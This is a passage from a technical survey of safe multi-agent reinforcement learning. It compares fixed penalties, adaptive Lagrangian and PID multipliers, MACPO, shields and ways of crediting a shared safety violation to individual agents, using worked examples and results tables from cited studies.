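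A penalty can also enforce a limit only if some policy can meet it. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason under a worst-case limit, considers a penalty that grows without bound. The optimal policy then satisfies the limit with probability 1, provided some policy can do so with a finite score. If none can, every policy scores minus infinity, and the penalty no longer separates bad policies from worse ones. To set an achievable limit, the paper measures the costs of correct answers from a model trained by imitation and uses a high quantile of them. The designer of a robot team could do the same with a scripted controller.

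### Measured effects on single learners

Three studies from 2026 closely measured the effects of fixed penalties, and all three trained a single learner. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one learner among scripted agents in a small grid world, such as a café, where a hidden rule forbids certain moves. A rule might close off a zone or prescribe the shape of a queue, for example. The learner earns 10 for each of two goals and loses 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per broken rule. The group trained a separate network for each of 50 rules, with both a plain architecture (MLP) and one suited to maps (CNN). They then repeated the training without the collision and rule penalties.

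In the results below, task success gives half credit for reaching one of the two goals. Safe success, which Li and colleagues call joint success, is the share of episodes in which the learner reaches both goals without breaking the rule.

| Network and layout | Task success, no penalties | Task success, penalties | Safe success, no penalties | Safe success, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, seen in training | 100% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
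| CNN, seen in training | 98.3% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| MLP, new | 23.7% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| CNN, new | 34.3% | 11.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Each figure comes from 150 test episodes, so the improvements in safe success on the seen layout amount to two and six episodes. But the learners stopped doing nearly all their work. On that layout, they waited on about 55% of steps overall, and on every step in about a fifth of episodes. Waiting was far from the best policy under this reward. A planner that knew the rule completed every test episode without breaking it, which would earn close to 20, whereas waiting through a 200-step training episode earns −20. Because Li and colleagues removed both penalties together, we can't tell from the experiment which penalty did more to stop the learners from moving.

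*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares penalties of 1 and 1,000 for each step in an unsafe state. It uses two simulated tasks in which following the path exactly breaks the safety limit. A wheeled vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side, in a lane that extends only 1.8 metres to either side. A quadrotor flies a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above the permitted ceiling. The last row shows, for comparison, the paper's own method, which uses a model of the dynamics to correct every action so that a safe recovery remains possible.

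| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Corrected actions | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

A penalty of 1 was too small to keep the vehicle in its lane. When the path is at its widest, staying at the edge of the lane loses about 7.6 in tracking reward per step, so the vehicle gets more reward by leaving. By this rough estimate, which ignores speed and heading, a penalty of 8 would have been enough. A penalty of 1,000 should favour the same policy as 8, one that keeps close to the edge, but the learned policy had twice the error of an existing safe policy. This is likely because the learner explores by adding randomness to its actions. Near the edge, a random deviation can incur the 1,000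 penalty, so the learner keeps a wide margin, even after the randomness is gone.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, got a better result with a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. In one task, the model has to finish a set of jobs and may make only a limited number of calls to an outside service. Extra calls still work and get more done, so breaking the limit earns more task reward than any permitted strategy. Shen checked every task with a reference solution that meets the goal within the rules. The penalty, weighted by λ, subtracts 1 if the model broke a rule at any point in the episode. The best compliant solution therefore scores highest when λ exceeds the extra task reward that the best rule-breaking solution earns.

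| 48 attempts per condition | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation, limited calls | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Safe success, limited calls | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, limited calls | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, more calls permitted | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The penalised model did more work and broke fewer rules than the original model. When calls were limited, it did about a quarter less work than the model trained on task reward alone, although some of that model's extra work came from calls it had no permission to make. When Shen permitted more calls, the penalised model went above the old limit in 93.8% of attempts, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service. The penalty worked less well on a model that had already learned to break rules, where further training eliminated only some of the violations.

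### Why large penalties can stop a learner from working

All three studies had a safe way to do the task, so its existence can't explain why the results differ so much. But it was much easier to find during training in some of them. Shen's model already completed nearly three quarters of its attempts safely before training, so the reward had plenty of good behaviour to reinforce. Yun and colleagues started the quadrotor from a policy that could follow the loop, to avoid poor early exploration. Their reward also penalises every step the vehicle spends away from its path, so standing still accumulates penalties.

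Li and colleagues' networks began with random moves and earned no reward until they reached a goal. Random moves probably run into penalties long before they reach a goal, and a network that learns from such experience will rate waiting above moving. The group also tried a bonus of 6 for each step towards the goal, with an equal loss for each step away. On the seen layout, task success rose to 39.0% for the MLP and 54.7% for the CNN, but safe success was 8.7% and 7.3%. The bonus got the networks moving again but didn't teach them the rule, because it rewarded progress by any route and the benchmark's designers had made the shortest route break the rule.

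Rare violations also make learning harder. Suppose a policy causes a violation in one episode in 1,000, and λ is 1,000, so the expected penalty per episode is 1. If training uses batches of 64 episodes, 94% of batches contain no violation, and the policy learns from the task reward alone. In most of the others, one episode scores about 1,000 below the rest. Many algorithms rescale the scores in each batch to a standard spread. The spread here is about 124 before rescaling, so a task gain of 1 shrinks to less than 0.01 and has almost no effect on the update. Shen's untrained model broke rules in more than a quarter of restricted attempts, so most batches would have contained episodes both with and without violations.

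The effect of a penalty weight also depends on the scale of the costs and rewards. In a grid world with holes, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports that a smaller cost for falling into a hole required a larger weight to get similar behaviour, as expected when the two are multiplied. A weight of 20 or 1,000 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cost and the task reward. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) multiplies every part of each agent's reward by 0.05, including a collision penalty of 3, because larger values made training unstable. This scaling doesn't change which policy is best, so the instability comes entirely from the learning process.

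### Fixed weights in teams

Multi-agent papers tend to report the weight the researchers chose, and full curves of return and safety against λ seem rare. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with fixed penalties and other baselines on eight simulated multi-robot tasks. They report that a small penalty left violations in place and a large one worsened task performance. The baselines also needed different settings in different environments, so a weight that works for one team task may not suit another.

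Some methods avoid choosing a penalty weight by blocking unsafe actions with a filter called a shield. A single shield for a whole team requires the agents to communicate, and the work of computing it grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) instead gives each agent its own shield, based only on what that agent observes. Such shields may not exist when safety depends on which agent does what, so the method orders the agents and lets each rely on the safety guarantees of those before it.

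A penalty offers no such guarantees, which gives teams a reason of their own to become overcautious: one agent's safe action may depend on another agent that is still learning. Suppose one robot can enter a doorway while a second robot holds the door. If the second robot holds it, entering earns the team 10. If it doesn't, the door hits the first robot, which counts as a violation and earns nothing. Staying out earns 0. If the second robot holds the door with probability q, entering is worth

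10q − λ(1 − q)

Early in training, q may be about one half, and any weight above 10 then discourages the first robot from entering. As it enters less often, the second robot learns less about holding the door, so the pair can stall at a return of 0, even though entering with the door held is safe and gives a return of 10 whatever the weight. With a weight of 5, entering has a positive expected return from the start, so the second robot gets the practice it needs at holding the door. Once it holds the door more than 90% of the time, even a weight of 90 doesn't discourage the first robot from entering.

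## Adjusting the penalty weight during training

A designer who doesn't know the right λ can let training search for it. The search uses the Lagrangian, which combines return, cost and budget in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training improves the policy for the current λ, just as it would under a fixed penalty. It then compares the team's cost with the budget and changes λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

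The step size α sets how quickly λ changes. λ rises when the cost is above the budget and falls when it is below, but it is kept from going below zero because a negative λ would reward the team for violations. If λ converges to a positive value, the cost must equal the budget.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

In the request example, let the budget be 0.05 violations per request, the step size 20 and the starting λ 0.5. Suppose the team always finds the best policy for the current λ before the next update. Executing everything causes 0.1 violations per request, which raises λ by 20 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 1. Executing nothing causes no violations, which lowers λ by 1.

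| Update | λ before the update | Requests executed | Violation rate | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | All | 10% | +1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | All | 10% | +1 |
| 10 | 9.5 | All | 10% | +1 |
| 11 | 10.5 | None | 0% | −1 |
| 12 | 9.5 | All | 10% | +1 |

From then on, λ alternates between 9.5 and 10.5. Violations then average 5% and the team executes half of all requests on average, matching the best policy within the budget. But each individual policy either exceeds the budget or does nothing, and the designer gets one or the other depending on when training stops. A smaller step size reduces the swing in λ but doesn't fix this, because the team still executes every request when λ is below 10 and none when it is above 10. The designer could save both policies and choose between them at random, as in the mixtures described earlier.

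Real policies change gradually, so the jumps become slow cycles. Suppose λ is above 10 and the executor's probability of executing a request is falling. When that probability reaches one half, the cost equals the budget, but λ is at its peak, so the probability keeps falling. By the time λ is back at 10, the team is executing far too few requests.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed such cycles with single simulated robots. They point out that the ordinary multiplier is what engineers call integral control, since it follows the running total of past excess cost. Their remedy is the full proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

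λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

I is the running total of excess cost, again never below zero, and the three gains K set the strength of each term.

- The proportional term depends on the present excess. It raises the penalty as soon as cost goes over the budget and lowers it as soon as cost falls below.
- The integral term keeps λ above zero when cost is exactly on budget. Without it, the penalty would vanish at that point and cost would rise again.
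- The derivative term raises λ while cost is climbing, even if it is still under the budget. It ignores falling cost.

In the request example, the proportional term makes λ fall as the executor's probability of executing falls, so the push towards executing less has already weakened by the time the probability reaches one half. The cycles shrink and the executor settles at one half, which no fixed λ could achieve. This depends on gradual learning, because a team that jumped to the best policy for each λ would go on executing everything or nothing.

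On a task where a four-legged robot has to press buttons without hitting obstacles, the proportional term damped the cycles at all four cost limits that Stooke and colleagues tried. Increasing K_I alone also removed the cycles, but λ then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The gains still depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is multiplied by ten, λ and all three gains must be too. Stooke and colleagues addressed this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning was then nearly the same when rewards were a tenth or ten times as large.

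*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier on its single-agent tasks, even after much tuning. Damping probably matters most when the ordinary multiplier's step size is badly chosen.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO

Gu and colleagues proposed two methods for teams in which every agent has its own policy network and its own cost limits. Both methods update the agents one after another, because updating them all at once can go wrong even if each change looks good by itself. For example, two robots may each learn to enter a doorway because the other has so far waited, and then collide.

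One round of MAPPO-Lagrangian goes as follows:

1. The team plays some episodes. A central critic estimates the reward advantage A_R of each joint action, and cost critics estimate a cost advantage A_C for each agent.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in random order.
3. It trains the first agent on the combined advantage A_R − λA_C, using PPO's clipped objective and that agent's own λ. An agent with several cost limits has one λ and one cost term for each.
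4. After each gradient step, the algorithm raises that agent's λ if its estimated cost is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. Gu and colleagues used five such steps per round.
5. The algorithm multiplies A_R by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the first agent's action, then moves on to the next agent.

Because of the last step, the second agent's learning gives more weight to actions that the first agent now takes more often. The second robot therefore trains with a partner that enters the doorway, which gives it a reason to wait. A mathematical identity supports this scheme. The advantage of a joint action equals the sum of the agents' individual advantages, each computed given the actions of the agents before it. So if the changes are small and no agent's update makes its own term negative on average, the team doesn't get worse.

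The published pseudocode updates each agent's λ using the cost critic's estimate rather than a count of violations. Each λ restarts from zero in every round, so it has only five steps to reach a useful value. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that five may be too few early in training and suggest taking more.

Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) applies the cost limit as a condition on every update. It looks for the change to an agent's policy that most improves the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy within a trust region around the old one. The trust region limits the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To make the problem solvable, the algorithm approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters, and the divergence as a quadratic one. It then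 shrinks the proposed step until reward improves and cost stays within the limit, as estimated from the recorded episodes.

Sometimes no such step exists, for example because the current policy is already unsafe. MACPO then takes a recovery step, which moves the parameters in the direction that lowers cost fastest within the trust region, regardless of the effect on reward.

### What the guarantees assume

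Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their procedure never lowers the return and never breaks a cost limit, at any point in training. The proof requires all of the following:

- The algorithm knows the exact advantages for every state and action.
- It limits the change in policy in every state, not just on average.
- The starting policy is already safe.
- Each agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action.

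The last condition excludes the shared payload. The limit on policy change is also extremely strict. The proof bounds the possible rise in cost by the total KL divergence of all agents multiplied by

4γ × (largest cost advantage) / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and a maximum advantage of 1, that factor is 39,600. If the expected cost is 1 below the limit and the estimated cost doesn't change, the total divergence can be at most 1/39,600. An agent that chooses each of two actions with 50% probability could then change those probabilities by less than 0.4 percentage points per update.

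The theorem does not cover MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian as people run them. It requires smaller steps than anyone uses to train neural networks. In practice, MACPO limits the average divergence over sampled states, learns its advantages from data, and may start from an unsafe policy. MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces the trust region with PPO's clipping.

In the original experiments, both methods started unsafe and soon brought costs down to around zero. MACPO reduced cost more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward. Shmueli and Shperberg later ran both on three simulated robots under much tighter limits than the benchmark's default. After 10 million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit on all three robots, while MACPO met it on only one, where its cost was exactly at the limit. MACPO is supposed to enforce the limit at every update, so its worse results suggest that the approximations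 matter more than the theorem.

Both methods also need critics that take in the whole team's state, which is impractical for large teams. In *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) restrict each agent to information from agents within κ links of it in a network of neighbours. They bound the error from this truncation and prove that sequential updates can still improve reward and respect the limits. Their practical algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-L, approached or beat MAPPO-Lagrangian in some simulated robot tasks once κ was at least 3. Its guarantees presumably weaken in the same way when neural networks replace exact values.

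### One multiplier or one per agent

When the budget applies to the whole team, a single λ is the natural choice. Shmueli and Shperberg use one, and so do Zheng and colleagues, who base it on the undivided team cost even though they divide that cost among the agents for the policy updates. When each agent has its own limit, each needs its own λ. Suppose each of five agents has a budget of 0.05, and one agent has a cost of 0.25 while the others have none. The mean cost is 0.05, so a single λ based on the mean doesn't change. With separate multipliers and a step size of 20, the λ of the agent over budget rises by 4 per update and the others fall by 1.

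Separate multipliers work poorly when one agent influences another's violations. In the request example, only the executor ever commits a violation. The reader's λ would fall to zero, and training would then reward the reader only for completed requests, including malicious ones.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) combines the two arrangements. Each agent's λ is updated from its own cost, but the team chooses actions using the average λ. As long as no agent's λ hits its lower or upper limit, this average moves exactly as a single multiplier updated from the mean cost would. In the five-agent case, if every λ starts at 10 and the costs don't change, the average stays at 10 for ten updates. By then the four safe agents' λs have reached zero and can't fall further, so the average begins to rise.

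For each pair of agents, the method learns the task reward and collision cost to expect from each pair of actions. Agents exchange messages to find a joint action with a high total of reward value minus λ times cost value. In one of the paper's examples, action A has a reward value of 10 and a cost value of 5, and action B has a reward value of 9 and a cost value of 1. The agents choose A when λ is below 0.25 and B when it is above.

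Agents use λ only when choosing actions, so the designer can change it after training and trace a trade-off curve from one model. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues did this on Simple Spread, a landmark-covering task, with teams of three to ten agents. As λ went from 0.05 to 1 with three agents, the team covered between 70% and 82% of landmarks at safety levels between 93% and 99%. The comparison methods gave one point per trained model, and none reached that region of coverage and safety.

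When λ was 5 or more, agents moved erratically and could cause new collisions, which suggests they were missing the best policy. One likely reason is that the cost values predict future collisions as if the team would pursue only its task after the current action, so they overstate the danger for a team that keeps avoiding collisions.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence proof does not strictly apply to the policy that the agents execute. The proof also requires each agent's movement to depend only on its own state and action, which rules out robots pushing the same load. Finally, it requires some policy that does strictly better than the limit, which was impossible in the experiments because the limit was zero collisions.

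When the budget is zero, cost can't fall below it, so any multiplier λ can rise but never fall. If early accidents drive λ too high, the update rule can't correct it.

### Measured cost, predicted cost and the long-run average

Shmueli and Shperberg train their agents mostly on episodes generated by a world model, a learned simulator of the environment. The policy learns from predicted rewards and costs, but they adjust λ using the costs of real episodes. This lets them prove a result about real costs that holds however inaccurate the world model is.

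The argument is short. Let C_k be the cost of the episode used in update k. Preventing λ from going below zero can only make it larger, so each update changes λ by at least α(C_k − d). Adding up K updates and dividing by αK gives

average cost ≤ d + (λ_K − λ_0)/(αK)

where λ_0 is the starting multiplier and λ_K the one after K updates. In the request example, λ has gone from 0.5 to 10.5 after 100 updates, so average cost can exceed the budget by at most 10/(20 × 100) = 0.005. The actual average is 5.5%, exactly at the bound. If λ stops growing, or grows more slowly than the number of updates, the long-run average meets the budget.

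The same algebra works for predicted costs, but it then limits the average predicted cost, not the average real cost. Shmueli and Shperberg compared predicted with real costs over 14-step stretches in 18 training runs, and the model underestimated the real cost in 17 of them. In the two settings they examined most closely, its predictions were about a third too low. If a model missed a third of the violations in the request example, a multiplier based on its predictions would settle at a real violation rate of 7.5% instead of 5%.

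The bound requires λ to carry over from one update to the next, so it wouldn't cover the MAPPO-Lagrangian pseudocode, where λ restarts from zero. The bound also doesn't show that λ will stop growing. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a case in which the model predicts no cost for an unsafe action, so the policy has no reason to avoid it, and λ grows forever while the team stays unsafe.

They also compared ways of setting λ in a StarCraft battle of eight units against eight, with a cost budget of zero. The cost is the number of units lost, and survivors count as lost if any enemy remains at the end. Each row averages three runs after 100,000 steps. Their λ multiplies rescaled advantages.

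| Rule for λ | Cost | Battles won | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% | 0 |
| Follows predicted cost | 2.49 | 95% | 0.22 |
| Follows measured cost | 2.05 | 95% | 0.54 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% | 1 |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% | 5 |
| PID on measured cost | 8.00 | 0% | 8.28 |

Measured cost did slightly better than predicted cost, but the gap was about the size of the variation between runs. A fixed weight of 1 did at least as well as either. The PID controller used gains chosen for robot tasks, and its proportional term alone added 8 to λ whenever the team lost all eight units. Within 600 steps, the agents were learning to avoid combat. This left enemies alive, which incurred the full cost of 8, so λ stayed high and the team never recovered.

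The ordinary multiplier, by contrast, rose too slowly. With a budget of zero, λ equals its tiny starting value plus the step size times the total of all past costs. At the step size used here, λ needed about 13,500 units of cost to reach 0.54 and would have needed roughly 25,000 to reach 1. In general, raising a multiplier from λ_0 to a higher value requires a total excess cost of at least the difference divided by the step size α, and that cost comes from violations during training. A higher starting value avoids some of those violations but risks the overcautious learning seen with large fixed penalties.

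### Which violations an average allows

A long-run average over training says little about any one policy, as the alternating executor showed. It also allows long unsafe periods. On a simulated four-legged robot controlled by two agents, with a limit of 25, Shmueli and Shperberg measured the following average costs during training:

| Training steps | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 6.8 |
| 700,000 | 53.1 |
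| 800,000 | 82.9 |
| 900,000 | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.4 |

The last checkpoint is within the limit, but shortly before it the team exceeded three times the limit. This does no damage in a simulator, but on real robots, or on a network with real users, the violations at 800,000 steps would matter as much as any later ones.

Even a single policy that meets its safety budget on average can have very bad episodes. *Saute RL* tested this with a simulated car driving past hazards to a goal. With an ordinary multiplier, the mean cost was 16.7, and the worst 1% of episodes reached 64. PID control lowered the mean to 13.7, but the worst 1% reached 83. The paper's own method, which treats the remaining safety budget as part of the state, had a mean cost of 0.2 and no cost in at least 99% of episodes, with only slightly lower task reward. These figures come from a single agent during training, but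 an average can hide bad episodes in a team too.

### Requiring safety at every moment

The epigraph methods mentioned earlier use no λ and limit the worst moment instead of the average. Wang and colleagues treat the task as something to finish at the lowest task cost, such as time or energy, and add a number z, the most task cost the team may use. For each z they look for the policy that minimises the larger of two quantities:

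max(worst safety value at any moment, task cost − z)

A positive safety value means a violation. If the result is zero or less, some policy stays safe throughout and has a task cost of z or less. The smallest such z is the lowest task cost the team can achieve safely.

Suppose a team can take one of three routes:

| Route | Task cost | Worst safety value | Result at z = 9 | Result at z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
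| Short | 8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 10 | −0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Long | 12 | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |

At z = 9 every result is positive, so no safe route has a task cost that low. At z = 10 the middle route's result reaches zero, so that route is the answer. The short route fails at every z because its lower task cost cannot reduce its safety value.

Zhang and colleagues define safety as zero violations in their epigraph method for multi-robot teams. They report that methods built for average cost train unstably under that definition. This may be partly because the multiplier can never fall. Earlier epigraph methods trained with randomly chosen values of z and had to search for the right one at every step of execution. Wang and colleagues instead compute z during training from two critics, one for task cost and one for the worst safety value, so the finished policy acts without searching.

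Meeting the requirement at every moment depends on the accuracy of those critics. If the safety critic fails to predict a collision, the policy can still cause one. Wang and colleagues also assume that the state and the actions fully determine what happens next, so handling an attacker who acts at random would require further work.

### Blocking unsafe actions

All these methods change what the team learns to prefer, while the shields mentioned earlier restrict its choices directly. In each state, a shield lists the agent's permitted actions, sets the probability of every other action to zero and scales up the probabilities of the permitted ones. The agent can't gain by breaking the rule, however much reward a violation would bring, and the protection can apply from the first step of training.

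To give that protection, a shield needs a definition of a violation and at least an approximate model of how actions lead to one. It also has to look ahead, because a robot moving at speed may reach a state from which every action ends in a crash, and the shield must block the earlier action that leads there. When agents choose separately, every combination of permitted actions has to be safe. If two robots collide only when both enter a doorway, a shield without communication must forbid one of them to enter, even when the other would have waited.

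*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) removes the need for a model by having the shield learn from violations as they happen. For each agent, a network scores every action, and the shield permits those above a threshold. The design guarantees each agent at least one permitted action. When a joint action causes a violation, training teaches the networks to give a low score to at least one agent's part in it.

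Melcer and colleagues tested shielding on a grid navigation task and on a cooking game where two agents share a small kitchen, with ten training runs for each. With shielding, collisions fell to zero in every environment. In the kitchen, shielded agents earned nearly as much reward as unshielded ones, which kept colliding late into training. Agents with a large collision penalty never learned to cook anything useful, and the researchers describe them as "afraid" to move.

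A learned shield can't protect the team while it is still learning, so it lacks the main advantage of a shield built in advance. This shield also works only if every agent observes the full state and every state has a safe action. Shielding only some of the agents may not be enough, particularly if they share a network with the rest.

The request example doesn't meet the condition on observation. The executor can't tell which requests are malicious, so a shield can rule out violations only by blocking every request.

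## Assigning a shared violation to the agents that caused it

A penalty weight or multiplier sets how much a violation reduces the team's reward, but it doesn't determine which agents should act differently. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with their three warehouse robots. All three push a payload right, directly towards an obstacle. To get past it, one robot has to push upwards while the other two keep pushing right. If the payload hits the obstacle and all three receive the same penalty, training makes every robot less likely to push right, including the two that should continue. Their corrections conflict, and the team can deadlock in front of the obstacle.

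Over enough episodes, equal penalties should still teach each robot the right behavior, because the team collides less often when the right robot happens to turn. But teammates' actions add noise to the signal, and this noise grows with the size of the team. Deshmukh and colleagues compared shared and individual signals on simulated tasks with a shared reward and no safety cost. They measured regret, the reward a team misses while learning. The shared signal led to slightly lower regret with two agents (0.116 against 0.125), but the individual signal led to lower regret with ten (0.102 against 0.125).

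### Counterfactual credit

One way to find an agent's part in a violation is to ask what would have happened if that agent alone had acted differently. If C(a) is the team's cost after the joint action a, agent i's counterfactual cost is

Dᵢ = C(a) − C(a with agent i's action replaced by a default action)

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so the agent can lower Dᵢ only by lowering the team's cost. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) describes the same calculation for rewards and points out that it needs an extra simulation for each agent and that the default action can be hard to choose. For a robot pushing a payload, the default might be to apply no force, but for a car in fast traffic, stopping may be the most dangerous action available.

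Their own method, COMA, avoids both drawbacks. It uses a central critic Q, which estimates the return from a state s and a joint action, and compares the agent's action with the average over its own policy:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a′)

The sum runs over all actions a′ available to agent i, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Foerster and colleagues applied this formula to rewards, but it also works with a critic that predicts costs. Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 6 if a robot pushes and 0 if it holds back, and the robot pushes half the time. The average is then 3, so pushing has a cost advantage of 3 and holding back has one of −3. With an accurate critic, subtracting this average reduces noise without changing the expected update.

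### Shapley division

Counterfactual costs need not add up to the team's cost. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, always does. Imagine that the agents switch one at a time from a safe default to the action they really took. Each agent's share is the cost added when it switches, averaged over all possible orders. For two agents A and B, A's share is

½ × [C(only A acts) − C(neither acts)] + ½ × [C(both act) − C(only B acts)]

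Three invented cases show how the two rules differ. In the first, two robots push a payload, and the penalty equals the depth of the impact. In the second, two robots collide if both enter a doorway. In the third, either of two agents can leak the same password. In all three cases, the penalty is 0 if neither agent acts.

| Case | Only A acts | Only B acts | Both act | Counterfactual cost (A, B) | Shapley share (A, B) |
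|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Doorway | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Password | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The counterfactual costs for the payload add up to 10, although the impact's cost was only 6. These values are still correct for training because each is the amount by which that robot could have lowered the team's cost by holding back. In the password case, neither agent could have prevented the leak alone, so both have a counterfactual cost of 0 and no reason to stop. If each leaks only 90% of the time, A's leak makes a difference in the 10% of cases where B does not leak, so the average signal is only 0.1. The Shapley value does better here because it also counts the orders in which A leaks first.

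However, fair shares can be too small to deter violations, like the equally split penalties described earlier. Suppose λ is 1 and the second robot to enter the doorway adds 0.7 to the shared task reward. The team is 0.3 worse off if both enter than if only one does. But with a Shapley share of 0.5, each robot gains 0.2 by entering after the other, so both enter. The counterfactual cost of 1 would keep the second robot out.

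### What the calculations cost

With ten agents, the default-action method needs ten extra simulations for every step it examines. COMA replaces these simulations with one pass through the critic for each agent. The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and returns one value for each action of the agent in question. With five agents and five actions each, it needs only 5 outputs instead of one for each of the 3,125 joint actions. But Deshmukh and colleagues point out that the critic still has to represent values across all those joint actions.

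An exact Shapley division needs the cost for every subset of agents, which means 4 subsets for two agents, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) adds that each subset takes several episodes to estimate if the environment is random. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) therefore sampled five subsets per agent at each step and used a critic instead of running new simulations. Sampled shares may no longer add up exactly to the total. In a StarCraft battle with eight units a side, their method won 90% of games on average, compared with 3% for COMA. In another with nine a side, it won 60%, compared with 90% for QMIX, which they attributed to cooperation mattering less on that map. These results concern rewards, and a method that divides rewards well may do worse on rare violations.

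Deshmukh and colleagues avoid a critic and extra simulations by fitting the team reward as a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action. This takes little computation but can miss effects that depend on a combination of actions, such as two agents colliding in a doorway. In a game where the reward depended on whether two agents' choices matched, the separate terms explained 18% of the variation in reward on new data, and adding terms for pairs of actions raised this to 64%.

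### How SafeDiSTL divides a cost

Zheng and colleagues' method, SafeDiSTL, uses the physics of the task to divide the cost. It works as follows:

1. It writes the safety rule as a signed margin. For the payload, the margin is its distance from the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance of 2 cm. A negative margin is a violation, and the lowest margin in the episode determines the episode's cost.
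2. It adds to the cost only when the violation becomes worse than any earlier one in the episode. This is the running-maximum cost.
3. It calculates how sensitive the episode's lowest margin is to each agent's action at each step.
4. At each step, it divides any new cost in proportion to these sensitivities.
5. It trains each agent on the shared reward advantage minus λ times that agent's own cost advantage.
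6. It adjusts λ using the team's undivided cost.

In this invented episode, the margins are in centimetres:

| Step | Margin | Violation | Worst so far | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The new penalties add up to 5, the depth of the worst violation, whereas adding up the violations at every step would give 12. The running maximum keeps the penalty close to the moments when the violation got worse. But after one deep collision, any number of shallower ones add no further penalty.

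The sensitivity in the third step is the size of a derivative:

zᵢ,ₜ = ‖ ∂(−ρ) / ∂aᵢ,ₜ ‖

Here ρ is the episode's lowest margin and aᵢ,ₜ is agent i's action at step t. The method differentiates through the simulator's equations of motion, so the derivative includes the delayed effects of a push. The exact minimum usually depends on a single moment, so the method calculates the derivative from a smoothed version of ρ that covers the whole episode. It still calculates the cost from the exact margin.

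Agent i's share wᵢ is its sensitivity divided by the sum of all agents' sensitivities at that step. Its cost is N × wᵢ × (new cost), where N is the number of agents. If three robots have sensitivities of 6, 2 and 2, their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a new cost of 3 becomes 5.4, 1.8 and 1.8. The factor N keeps the average at 3, which avoids the weak penalties that come from splitting a cost. With equal shares, every robot would get 3, as under an ordinary shared penalty.

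λ depends on the team's total cost, so dividing that cost among the agents affects which of them change their behaviour, but not how strictly the team has to keep to its budget.

### Results with the payload

Zheng and colleagues trained each method with six random seeds and tested every trained team from the same 500 starting positions. The results with one obstacle were:

| Method | Reached the goal | No violation | Safe success |
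|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no safety cost | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Equal shares, running-maximum cost | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

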